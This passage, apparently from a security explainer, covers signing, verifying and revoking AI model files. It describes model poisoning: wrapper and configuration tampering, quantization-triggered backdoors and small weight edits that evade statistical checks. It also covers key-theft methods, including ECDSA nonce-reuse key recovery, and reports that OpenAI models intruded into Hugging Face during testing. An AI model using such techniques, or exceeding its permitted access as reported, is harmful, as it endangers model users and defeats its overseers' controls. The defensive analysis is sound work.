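# Signed AI model files: key compromise, stale revocation lists and failing closed

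## How a model release is signed and checked

Developers distribute an AI model as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. Smaller ones hold the configuration, which specifies how a program assembles the network, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Since 2025, some publishers have digitally signed these files so that recipients can check who released a model and whether anyone altered it in transit. If a thief copies the publisher's signing key, anything the thief signs will also pass this check until each recipient's software receives notice that the key has been revoked.

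The *producer* trains the model and signs it. A *hub*, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, hosts it for download. A *mirror* is any other copy of the release, including a cache or a company's internal proxy. The *verifier* is the program at the receiving end that decides whether a model may be downloaded, loaded or kept running.

The name on a hub page is poor evidence of who made a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" on Hugging Face whose files contained a password-stealing program and no weights. Hubs can also be broken into. In July, TechNews' *Hugging Face 遭攻擊還原真相，竟是 OpenAI 模型闖禍* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had intruded into Hugging Face during internal testing. Reading a model's weights does not reveal whether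 it is malicious either. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model-signing work at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), pointed out on the foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that users discover a malicious model only when they run it.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the owner shares freely. A digital signature is a value that the owner computes from a message and the private key. Nobody can produce it without the private key, but anyone with the public key can check that it matches the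 message.

Whoever checks a signature also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name and gives the start and end of its validity. A certificate authority (CA) checks applicants and signs their certificates, and software trusts a CA by storing the CA's own "root" certificate in advance. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an independent service that a piece of data existed at a given moment. Without one, the signer, or someone who has stolen the key, can put any date on a signature.

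### Signing a release of three files

A small model release might consist of config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors, which holds the weights. NVIDIA and IBM sign such sets of files with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) sets out the format. An OMS signature is "detached", meaning that it is stored in a separate file beside the model, so the producer doesn't have to repackage the weights. The reference software is model-signing, a Python library developed within Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that issues free short-lived certificates and keeps a public log of signatures.

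The library first hashes every file in the model's directory, leaving out git's bookkeeping files by default. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for this step, describes it as the slowest part of the process, since the time grows with the size of the model on disk. One Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalogue takes up 131 GB. The library can split large files into 1 GB shards and hash the shards in parallel, but this makes the list of hashes longer.

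The list of files and hashes is the *manifest*. The library writes it into an in-toto statement, in-toto being a standard format for claims about software. A statement has a subject, which identifies the thing the claim concerns, and a predicate, which holds the claim. In OMS the subject is the model as a whole, identified by a single root hash, and the predicate lists the individual files. (The library's README still describes an arrangement with one subject per file; the newer documentation puts the list in the predicate.)

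Next comes the signature. The library wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, which keeps the signed text and the signature over it in one file. The signature covers the type of the text as well as its content, so nobody can lift it from one kind of document and pass it off on another. Last, the library places the envelope in a Sigstore bundle together with the "verification material", meaning whatever a verifier needs from the signer's side to check the signature. Simplified, and with invented hashes, the finished file looks like this:

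```
Sigstore bundle (model.sig)
  verification material: key identifier, or certificate(s), or
                         certificate plus log entry
  DSSE envelope
    in-toto statement
      subject:    my-small-model     root hash 9f2c...
      predicate:  config.json        41ab...
                  model.safetensors  c07e...
                  tokenizer.json     88d1...
    signature over the statement
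```

Linux distributions sign each package separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives the main reason not to sign model files this way: a user could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still pass. Signing the whole release as one large archive would prevent this, but a user who needed only two of the files would have to fetch and check all of them. A signed manifest also ties the files together, but lets a verifier check only the ones it will load.

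### Checking it

Verification runs through the same layers from the outside in. The verifier opens the bundle and checks the envelope's signature against a key or identity it already trusts. If the signature is valid, the verifier extracts the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk, and compares each hash with the signed value. It should accept the model only if everything matches. In Red Hat's walkthrough, deleting config.json from a small signed IBM Granite model makes the check fail with "Signature mismatch".

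Consumers need to check the manifest's signature before relying on its hashes, because anyone who can change a file can also change an unsigned list of hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper that the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, therefore tells consumers to begin with the signer's identity, compare it with their organisation's policy on whom to trust, and only then check the files. The paper also covers using the same machinery to sign a *provenance record*, a statement of how the producer made an artifact and from what inputs, or a claim such as a benchmark score. The signature shows who made the claim, but whether the claim is true or the model is any good depends on the producer.

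The software that verifies a model can itself have a bug that lets an altered model through. Sigstore's *Releases* records that version 1.0.1 of the library fixed such a bug in the command-line tool. When verification failed, the tool also printed that it had passed, and exited with the code for success. A deployment script that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. Engineers say a system fails open if it proceeds when a check has not succeeded, and *fails closed* if it refuses to proceed.

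### What the verifier must know beforehand

The bundle travels with the model, so an attacker who replaces the model can replace the bundle too, and the verifier needs some information that arrives by another route. The library therefore has a default method for signing but none for verifying. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the library's reference documentation, explains that no sensible default exists. The information the user must supply depends on how the producer signed the model.

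| Signing mode | What the verifier must already have | What the bundle brings |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The producer's public key | An identifier for the key, or in older bundles the key itself |
| Certificate chain | A root certificate it trusts | The signer's certificate and any links up to the root |
| Keyless | The signer's expected identity and login provider, and Sigstore's own root keys | A short-lived certificate and a log entry with the time of signing |

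Bare keys are the simplest to understand but the most awkward to manage, because each user needs an authentic copy of every producer's public key and has to find out whenever a producer changes keys.

With a certificate chain, the user stores one root and the producer can issue new signing keys beneath it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes such a system. The user downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the NGC site, passes it to the verification command, and can then check NVIDIA's models wherever the files came from. The check depends on that first download being genuine, since someone who controlled it could supply a false certificate along with false models. The documented command takes only a certificate and no signer's name, so it suits a company with its own CA better than one that uses a public CA, whose other customers hold certificates under the same root.

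Keyless signing replaces the long-lived key with a login. The signer, or an automated build system, proves its identity to a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that binds this identity to a newly made key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as valid just long enough to sign one model. The signing software uses the key once and throws it away, and Sigstore enters the signature in its public log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The verifier needs no key from the producer, but it must know which identity to expect. If it accepts any identity, anyone with a Google account can produce a signature that passes. For the Granite models, IBM tells users to require a particular IBM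 account, authenticated by IBM's own login service.

### A valid signature and a fresh one

If the operator of a mirror changes one number in config.json, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the operator updates the manifest to match, the producer's signature is no longer valid for it. If the operator then signs the new manifest, the signature comes from a key or a name that the verifier does not trust. A company can therefore download 100 GB of weights from the nearest mirror without trusting its operator. The CoSAI paper describes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated". This is correct for the contents of files, provided that users run the check against the right key.

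The mirror's operator can still serve an old release with its valid signature, or withhold the news that the producer has revoked a key.

The signature check cannot detect a stolen key, because it uses only the files, the bundle, and the key, certificate or identity that the verifier already holds, and not the key's current status. Suppose a producer signs a model in January with a bare key, a thief copies the private key in March, and the producer announces the theft in April. In May, a server that stored the public key in January checks a file that the thief signed the night before. The file passes, which is correct in the narrow sense that a holder of the private key signed those exact bytes. A bare-key bundle also carries no independent date, so even an administrator who knows about the theft cannot tell the January release from the thief's by the signatures alone.

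The server lacks *revocation*, a notice that a key, an identity or an artifact should no longer be trusted. A valid signature doesn't provide a verifier's *revocation state*, which is its current record of such notices, or *freshness*, which is evidence that the record is recent enough to rely on.

Model-signing tools have so far not handled revocation themselves. The README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains how to verify a model with a key, a certificate or an identity, but documents no step for checking whether the producer has since withdrawn it. The CoSAI paper does not discuss revocation. It comes closest when it advises a consumer who catches a signer in a false claim to trust that signer less afterwards, but it does not explain how other consumers would find out. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a newer build of the library, automatically fetches updated keys through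 TUF, a system for secure updates. But those keys belong to the Sigstore service, and having current copies of them does not show whether someone has broken into a producer's account.

Maruseac recommends the keyless mode partly because it frees signers from worrying about leaked keys and revocation. That seems half right. A key that exists for minutes is hard to steal, but anyone who can log in as the producer, or run the producer's build system, can get a new certificate in the producer's name and create a signature that will verify for years. A producer who monitors Sigstore's log can at least see that this has happened.

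OMS is new, and most measurements of slow or missing revocation come from software updates and web certificates. Those systems also distinguish between a valid signature and a fresh one, and their problems with this distinction have been documented for much longer.

### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest, signing every model it has published in the NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marking each with a "Signed" badge. Users still have to check the signature themselves by downloading the model, its signature and the certificate, then running a command. NVIDIA's account gives no figure for how many users do this.

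It is less clear how Kaggle signs and checks models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described a "prototyped implementation" in which the hub signs each model at upload under the uploader's identity, verifies it and displays the result. In July 2026, Maruseac said on the podcast that Kaggle's upload library calls the signing library and that Kaggle's servers verify the signature. Yet the documentation that Kaggle (2026) published in June with version 1.0.2 of its client library shows no signing or verification step for uploads or downloads, and the client's listed dependencies do not include the model-signing library. Kaggle's servers or another Kaggle package may do some of this work, but nothing in the documentation suggests that an ordinary download ends with a signature check on the user's machine.

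Hugging Face had no signing feature of its own in late 2025, ralphbean noted in the project issue *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, though the OMS developers had it on their roadmap. Producers can still upload a signature file beside their weights. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break it.

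Programs that load models could do all this automatically. Google (2025) announced in April that it planned to build the library into hub uploads and machine-learning frameworks. Fifteen months later, Maruseac still described PyTorch and similar frameworks refusing a badly signed model as a future possibility, and listed Ollama, a popular tool that downloads models behind the scenes, among the places where volunteers could add a check. Companies that run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of servers, can validate them with the add-on introduced in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. Someone who downloads a signed Granite model and opens it in PyTorch in the usual way gets no signature check unless they run one themselves.

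## What the signature covers, and when it is checked

A user who checks the signature can still load a tampered model, even if nobody has stolen a key. The signature may not cover every file that affects how the model behaves. Many people also run a compressed copy of the weights that the original producer never signed. Finally, any file can change after a program checks it but before a program reads it.

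### Files outside the signature

A chat model needs more than weights to produce an answer. A chat template, a short text with simple programming instructions, arranges the user's messages in the format the model saw in training. Wrapper code sends the result to the model and may edit the reply before displaying it. Configuration files set options for both. If a publisher signs only the weights (partial signing), anyone who can edit the other files can change what users see without changing any signed data.

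Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models, including Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5.4-mini. They did not change the models, only the wrapper code and a configuration file. The changes took effect only in combination and were hard to spot by inspecting either file alone. The wrapper then added a visible banner to the model's reply, an effect chosen to be harmless.

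In the main test, which used five models, the altered output got through in 91 to 100% of cases without a defence. With only the weights signed, it still got through in 75 to 82%. Scanners for the configuration and the wrapper, and a filter for suspicious prompts, left the figure between 68 and 80%. The drop under partial signing is hard to interpret, because a signature on the weights cannot interfere with a wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute figures below 100% to the formatting, parsing and filtering of replies. The altered code itself ran every time its conditions held, which seems the more useful result.

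Ordinary testing would probably miss such a change. Accuracy moved by less than two percentage points on six of the seven benchmarks, partly because the scoring programs extract the answer and ignore the text around it. A demonstration app with the altered files also ran on Hugging Face's hosting service without triggering a security warning.

The defence is to sign the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, and to verify all of it when the model runs. Arif and colleagues argue that this design rules out the attack, because any edited file would no longer match the signed manifest. Their argument holds when an attacker alters a release after its publisher has signed it. But a malicious publisher can sign a malicious wrapper, so the user still has to require a signature from a publisher they trust.

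By default, an OMS signature covers a chat template stored in the model's directory. Wrapper code often comes from somewhere else, such as an example project on GitHub, and developers keep editing it after deployment. Arif and colleagues propose a further check for these cases, which compares the live wrapper with a trusted hash and logs the result for each reply. This check needs a source for the trusted hash, such as a signed manifest.

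### The compressed copies people run

Producers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. People who run models on their own computers usually prefer a *quantized* version, which needs much less memory because it stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. These versions usually use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. A third party typically makes the GGUF file. Quantization changes the stored weights, so the producer's signature on the original files cannot match the GGUF file.

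Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. They describe the quantized file Q as the output of a conversion T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

W is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe that sets the precision of each part of the model. C is the calibration data, which indicates how much each weight matters. M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template. E is the environment, meaning the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it and the processor type. A verifier who has all five can run T and compare the hash of the result with the hash of Q.

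Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 contained enough information for a bit-for-bit rebuild. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. For this reason, Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which are the descriptions that publishers write for each repository. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor used to build it. The source weights and calibration data were much easier to find. Both were available for 148 repositories, though this is a generous count because it accepts the parent model's weights in place of a fine-tuned model's own.

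Liu and Tsai next tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced the weights of one file. Once they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers, and five on an ARM processor.

One missing setting was the full quantization recipe. The cards gave the label "Q4_K_M", a standard llama.cpp preset, but the publisher had kept some parts of the three newer models at higher precision. The other was how the compiler handles expressions of the form a × b + c. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or round only once at the end, and the results can differ in the last digit.

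Quantization can turn a difference that small into a different file. The file stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, and each group of weights shares a scale, so a weight is roughly scale × code. The conversion program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two candidates are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can change which one the program picks, and it then writes different codes. Turning off the one-step operation gave identical files on both processor types in the main comparison, which covered four quantization formats. This had no measurable effect on quality in the one model tested, but llama.cpp still did not turn the operation off by default in September 2026.

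The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that tailors its code to the machine compiling it, and none of the six setups that Liu and Tsai tried matched the publisher's. They also recomputed one set of calibration data from the same text that the publisher had used, and none of its 186 entries came out exactly the same. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, but using the recomputed set changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file.

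All eight attempts started from the GGUF publisher's own 16-bit conversion of the model, which is one step removed from the files a producer would sign. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for only one repository, and their result matched the publisher's exactly.

### Signing the quantized file

The person who makes a quantized file can sign it. The signature shows who made the file, but not whether it is a faithful conversion of the producer's weights, because someone who inserts a backdoor during the conversion can sign the result too. To check the conversion, someone has to repeat it and compare the two files.

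Checking that a model closely matches the original is not enough, because small edits can change its answers without being detected. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small edits could pass for normal variation between machines. In their trials, a much smaller set of edits to the stored representation of a single word changed the model's answer two times out of three while staying below every threshold of their statistical tests. In one trial, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

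Checking a random sample of the file saves work only when the tampering is widespread. If m of a file's N blocks have been altered, a verifier that rebuilds k blocks at random has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N) of finding an altered one. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, the verifier would need to rebuild about 810,000 blocks. To have the same chance of catching a single altered block, it would need to rebuild 95% of the file.

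Even an exact match does not show that the source was safe. Liu and Tsai cite earlier work, *Mind the Gap*, on full-precision weights prepared so that the model behaves maliciously only after quantization. An honest conversion of those weights produces the harmful file, and an honest rebuild reproduces it.

### What a provenance record would have to contain

To make a quantized file checkable, its maker would need to sign a provenance record that pins down every input to the conversion:

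| Item in the record | Why a rebuild needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | Links the copy to a particular source |
| Recipe for every part of the model | A label such as "Q4_K_M" leaves choices open |
| Hash of the calibration data, with the data itself available | Recomputing it gives slightly different values |
| Release of the conversion program, compiler settings and processor type | Each can change the stored weights |
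| Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | They affect behaviour, and a rebuild copies them without judging them |
| Hash of the quantized file | Gives the rebuilder something to compare with |

Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders publish signed results, so ordinary users can rely on a confirmed match without repeating the conversion. The link to the source would also help trace copies of a model that its producer has withdrawn.

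Existing formats cover parts of this list. An OMS manifest includes the calibration data if the file is in the directory, but doesn't link it to the quantized file made from it. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the conversion program. The program's hash identifies one compiled copy, but someone with a different processor can't work out from it how to build an equivalent. SLSA, a framework for describing how software was built, has general fields that could hold the calibration data and build settings, but doesn't require anyone to fill them in for this purpose.

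The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is better known for signed records of where photos and videos came from, but its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these records to models. A C2PA manifest lists a model's component files as "ingredients", each with a hash and a location, and can list the training data in the same way. For a fine-tuned model or a LoRA adapter (a small add-on that modifies a base model and cannot run without it), the ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data. Producers can also record each saved stage of training as an ingredient of the next.

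This works for questions about ancestry, such as which base model a fine-tuned version came from. But the guidance doesn't discuss quantization, and a manifest that only named the base model as an ingredient of a GGUF file wouldn't give anyone enough information to test the claim. C2PA lets a producer attach a statement about the software and hardware used to create a model. That statement could include the build settings if the guidance specified which ones to list.

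### Checking at upload, download and load

A hub can check a model once, at upload, for everyone who downloads it. This catches damaged files and uploads by the wrong signer, but misses anything that changes later on the hub or on a mirror. A check at download catches those changes, but only a check at load also catches changes to the copy on the user's disk.

The time between checking a file and using it is a *check-to-use gap*, known to security engineers as "time of check to time of use". *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined where this gap occurs in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. Before Kubernetes starts a job, it can apply an "admission" check to the job's description. This works well for a model packaged as a container image, the standard format for distributing server software, because the description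 can identify the image by its hash, and the software that fetches the image rejects any image with a different hash.

Most KServe users instead give an address in cloud storage or on Hugging Face, and a helper program downloads the files after the admission check. By then the address may lead to different files. Kliukovkin therefore proposes putting the signature check in the helper, the only part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared in July 2026.

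This would narrow the gap but not close it. The helper leaves the verified files in storage that other programs in the same job may share, and a compromised program could alter them. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, the helper doesn't run again, so the server reloads whatever is in that storage without a new check.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check to the last step before use by hashing the weights once they are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), where the model will run. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also favours checking on the GPU, because an attacker with access to its memory could alter weights that the main processor (CPU) had already approved.

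A loader can easily reopen the gap between checking a file and loading it by accident. Spoczynski and Melara's example loader reads a model file to hash it, then passes the file's path to PyTorch, which reads the file from disk again. An attacker who replaced the file between the two reads would get an unchecked model loaded. A loader can avoid this by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading that copy.

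Sentry's model check covers the weights, which the GPU holds. The chat template, configuration and wrapper stay on the CPU side, so a system that relied on the GPU check alone would leave them unchecked, as partial signing does. Those files are small enough to check separately with almost no overhead.

### The cost of hashing

Kliukovkin measured how much SHA-256 hashing adds to a download, using files the size of models with about 7 billion and 70 billion weights on a rented cloud server:

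| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing a file during the download adds almost no time, because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 7% for the smaller file and 53% for the larger. The server's 32 GB of memory still held the smaller file when that pass began, but the server had to read the larger one back from disk.

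The extra 1,186 seconds for 140 GB correspond to about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's maximum speed. The slow disk therefore accounts for most of the 53% overhead, which should be much smaller on a server with fast local drives. On a very fast connection, however, hashing might no longer keep up with the download.

Packaging the model as a container image makes the earlier admission check possible but slows the first start. With a 140 GB model, the first start took 4,586 seconds, about twice as long as from cloud storage. Later starts on the same server took 12 seconds because the image was already there, while the cloud-storage route downloaded everything again, which took about 41 minutes.

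The best measurements of checks at load come from Gan and Ghodsi, though their largest model, GPT2-XL, has only 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes to hash every time it loaded. Their fastest GPU method was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU across the models and hash functions they tried. For GPT2-XL, it needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory, while a simpler method that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed an extra 8.6 GB.

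The 269 figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to speed up, the speedup was at most 30 times on the same graphics card and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The comparison also favours the GPU, which hashed thousands of 8,192-byte blocks at once and combined the results, while the CPU hashed the model in sequence on a machine with 64 cores. Splitting the work among those cores would have narrowed the difference. Combining block hashes also gives a different value from hashing a file from start to finish, so the producer would have to sign the combined hash for the GPU check to work.

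Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. They also estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB would need 50 to 100 hours of CPU time to check them all. That is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB, which is inconsistent with their first CPU estimate. The GPU estimate is at least physically plausible. At the 32 GB per second they quote for the link between CPU and GPU, 100 GB takes about three seconds to transfer, and the weights have to cross that link before the model can run anyway.

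## How signing keys and signer identities are compromised

A verifier that hashes every file just before loading it will still accept a malicious model signed with the key or identity it expects. An attacker can get such a signature by copying a stored key, calculating a weak one, misusing a service that signs on request, taking over the account or build pipeline behind keyless signing, or taking over the organisation that issues certificates. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software, except for one that involves cameras.

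### Copying a stored key

A private key is small, only 32 bytes for a common type. Anyone who can read the file or memory that holds it can copy it and sign files on their own computer. The owner still has the original, so they may not notice the theft. A bare key has no expiry date, so the thief can use it until every verifier has stopped trusting it.

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files and traced some to 284 certificates with stolen keys. Such malware was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, an average of 66 days after it was signed. Nearly 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files after the theft, which suggests that their owners had not noticed. The study identified thefts mainly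 from certificate authorities' records of why they revoked certificates, so it leaves out thefts that nobody discovered.

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates twice in 2026, although it knew of no misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the automated job that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library, on 31 March. The job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps. OpenAI concluded from the order of events within the job that the malware had probably not copied the signing material, but it still treated the certificate as compromised. The job had fetched one of its components by a label that could be reassigned to different code, instead of by a fixed hash, and had no rule against installing packages published only hours before.

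OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April but planned not to revoke the certificate until 8 May, because revoking it immediately could have stopped genuine copies of its apps from opening for the first time. It could wait because Macs also check for notarization, Apple's separate approval of each app. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse new approvals under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app by default even if its signature was valid. OpenAI also reviewed past approvals and found no unexpected ones. The *exposure window* is the time from the compromise until a verifier stops accepting what the attacker signs. Without notarization, it could have lasted 38 days.

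On 13 May, five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced another certificate replacement. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that malware from a different library had reached two employees' computers and, through them, code repositories that held signing certificates for several operating systems. The two computers did not yet have the protections that the company was still introducing after the Axios incident. OpenAI planned to revoke the old macOS certificate on 12 June.

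A model producer in the same position would have fewer options. A server that checks a model with a bare key does not require a second approval, so the producer cannot block new forgeries while leaving the old key in use for a month. The producer has to revoke the key, re-sign its genuine releases and give users the new public key.

### Keys that an attacker can calculate

An attacker can also obtain some private keys without accessing the owner's systems, which leaves the owner no trace of the compromise. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

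The public record for factoring an RSA modulus stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*).

The work that the fastest known factoring method requires grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts RSA-260, an 862-bit key, at 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 possible keys. The same formula, scaled to match, gives about 80 bits of security for a 1024-bit key and 110 for a 2048-bit key. A 1024-bit key would therefore take between 60 and 80 times as much work to break as RSA-260, and a 2048-bit key about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one. These are rough estimates, and better software or hardware can make each step faster.

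The factoring record doesn't directly threaten keys made for the model-signing library, which accepts only elliptic-curve keys on the standard curves P-256, P-384 and P-521. Factoring doesn't break these keys, and P-256 offers about 128 bits of security. But a company that signs models with certificates may still use RSA higher in the certificate chain, where an attacker who factored a short key could issue false certificates.

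Even a long signing key is insecure if the program that generated it used too little randomness. If a faulty program used only 32 bits, an attacker could generate all 4.3 billion possible keys and find the one that matches the public key. The owner would then have to replace every key the program had made.

Bad randomness can also expose a good key later. ECDSA, the usual signature method for these curves, needs a new secret number k for each signature. A signature on a message with hash h consists of two numbers, r and s, where

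s = (h + r·d) / k,

d is the private key, and the arithmetic is done modulo a fixed public number. If a signer uses the same k for two messages, r is the same in both signatures. Anyone can then subtract one equation from the other to get k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂), and from that the private key d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r. Two published model signatures would be enough.

### Misusing a signer that keeps its key

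Producers can prevent a signing key from being copied by keeping it inside a hardware device or a remote service that accepts a hash and returns a signature. The software industry now requires such hardware for publicly trusted code-signing certificates. An attacker who can send requests to the device can still get valid signatures until that access ends, and those signatures stay valid afterwards.

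On 27 August 2025, Nikon announced an authenticity service for its Z6III camera, which signs photographs with C2PA records of their origin (Nikon, 2025). Within days, a photographer, Adam Horshack, bypassed the authenticity check by using the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several pictures into one (heise, *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*). The camera would then put a valid signature on an image that should not have received one.

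Nikon told registered users by email that it had confirmed the problem on 4 September, had suspended the service and would stop issuing certificates, according to the copy in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon also decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers lost their certificates too, because an improperly signed picture carries the same kind of signature as a genuine one, so Nikon had no easy way to revoke only the bad certificates.

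A model producer's signing server has the same weakness if it signs whatever directory a job gives it. If the server records the hash of everything it signs, the producer can compare that list with its intended releases and revoke only the signatures on files it didn't mean to release. Without such a record, the producer would have to revoke everything, as Nikon did.

Attackers can sometimes reuse an existing signature instead of requesting a new one. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* describes criminals who distributed ConnectWise's validly signed remote-access program disguised as a banking app. The program kept its settings in a part of the file that the signature did not protect, so the criminals could make it connect to their own server. Replacing the key would not fix this, because the attackers exploit the signed program itself.

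### Taking over the account or the build pipeline

Keyless signing uses no long-lived key that an attacker could steal. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the signing key can be kept in memory and never written to disk. An attacker can instead target the signer's login, because the certificate authority accepts a token from the login provider as sufficient proof of identity.

An attacker who takes over a signer's login account can request new certificates. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that account compromise "is not handled by Sigstore" and leaves recovery to the login provider. It recommends two-factor authentication, but Sigstore cannot check through the login protocol whether an account uses it. Sigstore records every certificate in a public log, where the account's owner could spot one they had not requested.

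Recovering the account stops the attacker from making new signatures but doesn't invalidate the old ones. The attacker's certificate expired long ago, but the log correctly records that the signing happened while it was valid. The producer could tell verifiers to reject the identity, but they would then reject genuine releases too. Kjell and De Araujo (2025) pointed out in a conference talk that nobody can delete a false entry from the signature log, and that most people would rather recover their identity than abandon it. If the producer keeps the identity, verifiers need either a list of the bad artifacts or the period for which to distrust the identity's signatures.

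Automated build systems log in too, and an attacker can misuse one without knowing anyone's password. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, the maker of the JavaScript libraries that later reached OpenAI's two computers. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack on TanStack's build jobs, which ran on GitHub:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from an outside copy of the project. One of TanStack's jobs automatically ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
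2. That code put malicious files in a cache of downloaded packages, which the project's release job also used.
3. When the release job next ran, it loaded the malicious files. They searched the job's memory for its login token, then used it to publish packages and sign their provenance records through Sigstore.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The provenance records on the TanStack packages had valid signatures and named the correct repository, build service and release job. A verifier that required the expected identity would have accepted all of these TanStack packages.

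According to SLSA, the packages' provenance reached only Build Level 2, not Level 3 as some reports said. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and signed records but does not keep builds from interfering with each other. Level 3, the standard for strongly isolated builds, would have required GitHub's service to stop one job from poisoning another's cache and to keep signing credentials out of the build's reach. Level 3 would not stop every attack of this kind, because a secure build service can still build malicious source code and accurately record the process.

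Both release jobs that published malicious packages failed, which was an unusual trace for the attack to leave. They failed because a test had caught a problem, but the packages were already out. Ordinary verification tools don't check whether a job succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes.

A producer that signs models from an automated job faces the same risk. SLSA also suggests having someone else rebuild the software from source, since a clean rebuild would differ from a poisoned build. With a large model, it is realistic to repeat a conversion such as quantization, but repeating the whole training run would usually cost too much.

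### Taking over the issuer or the root

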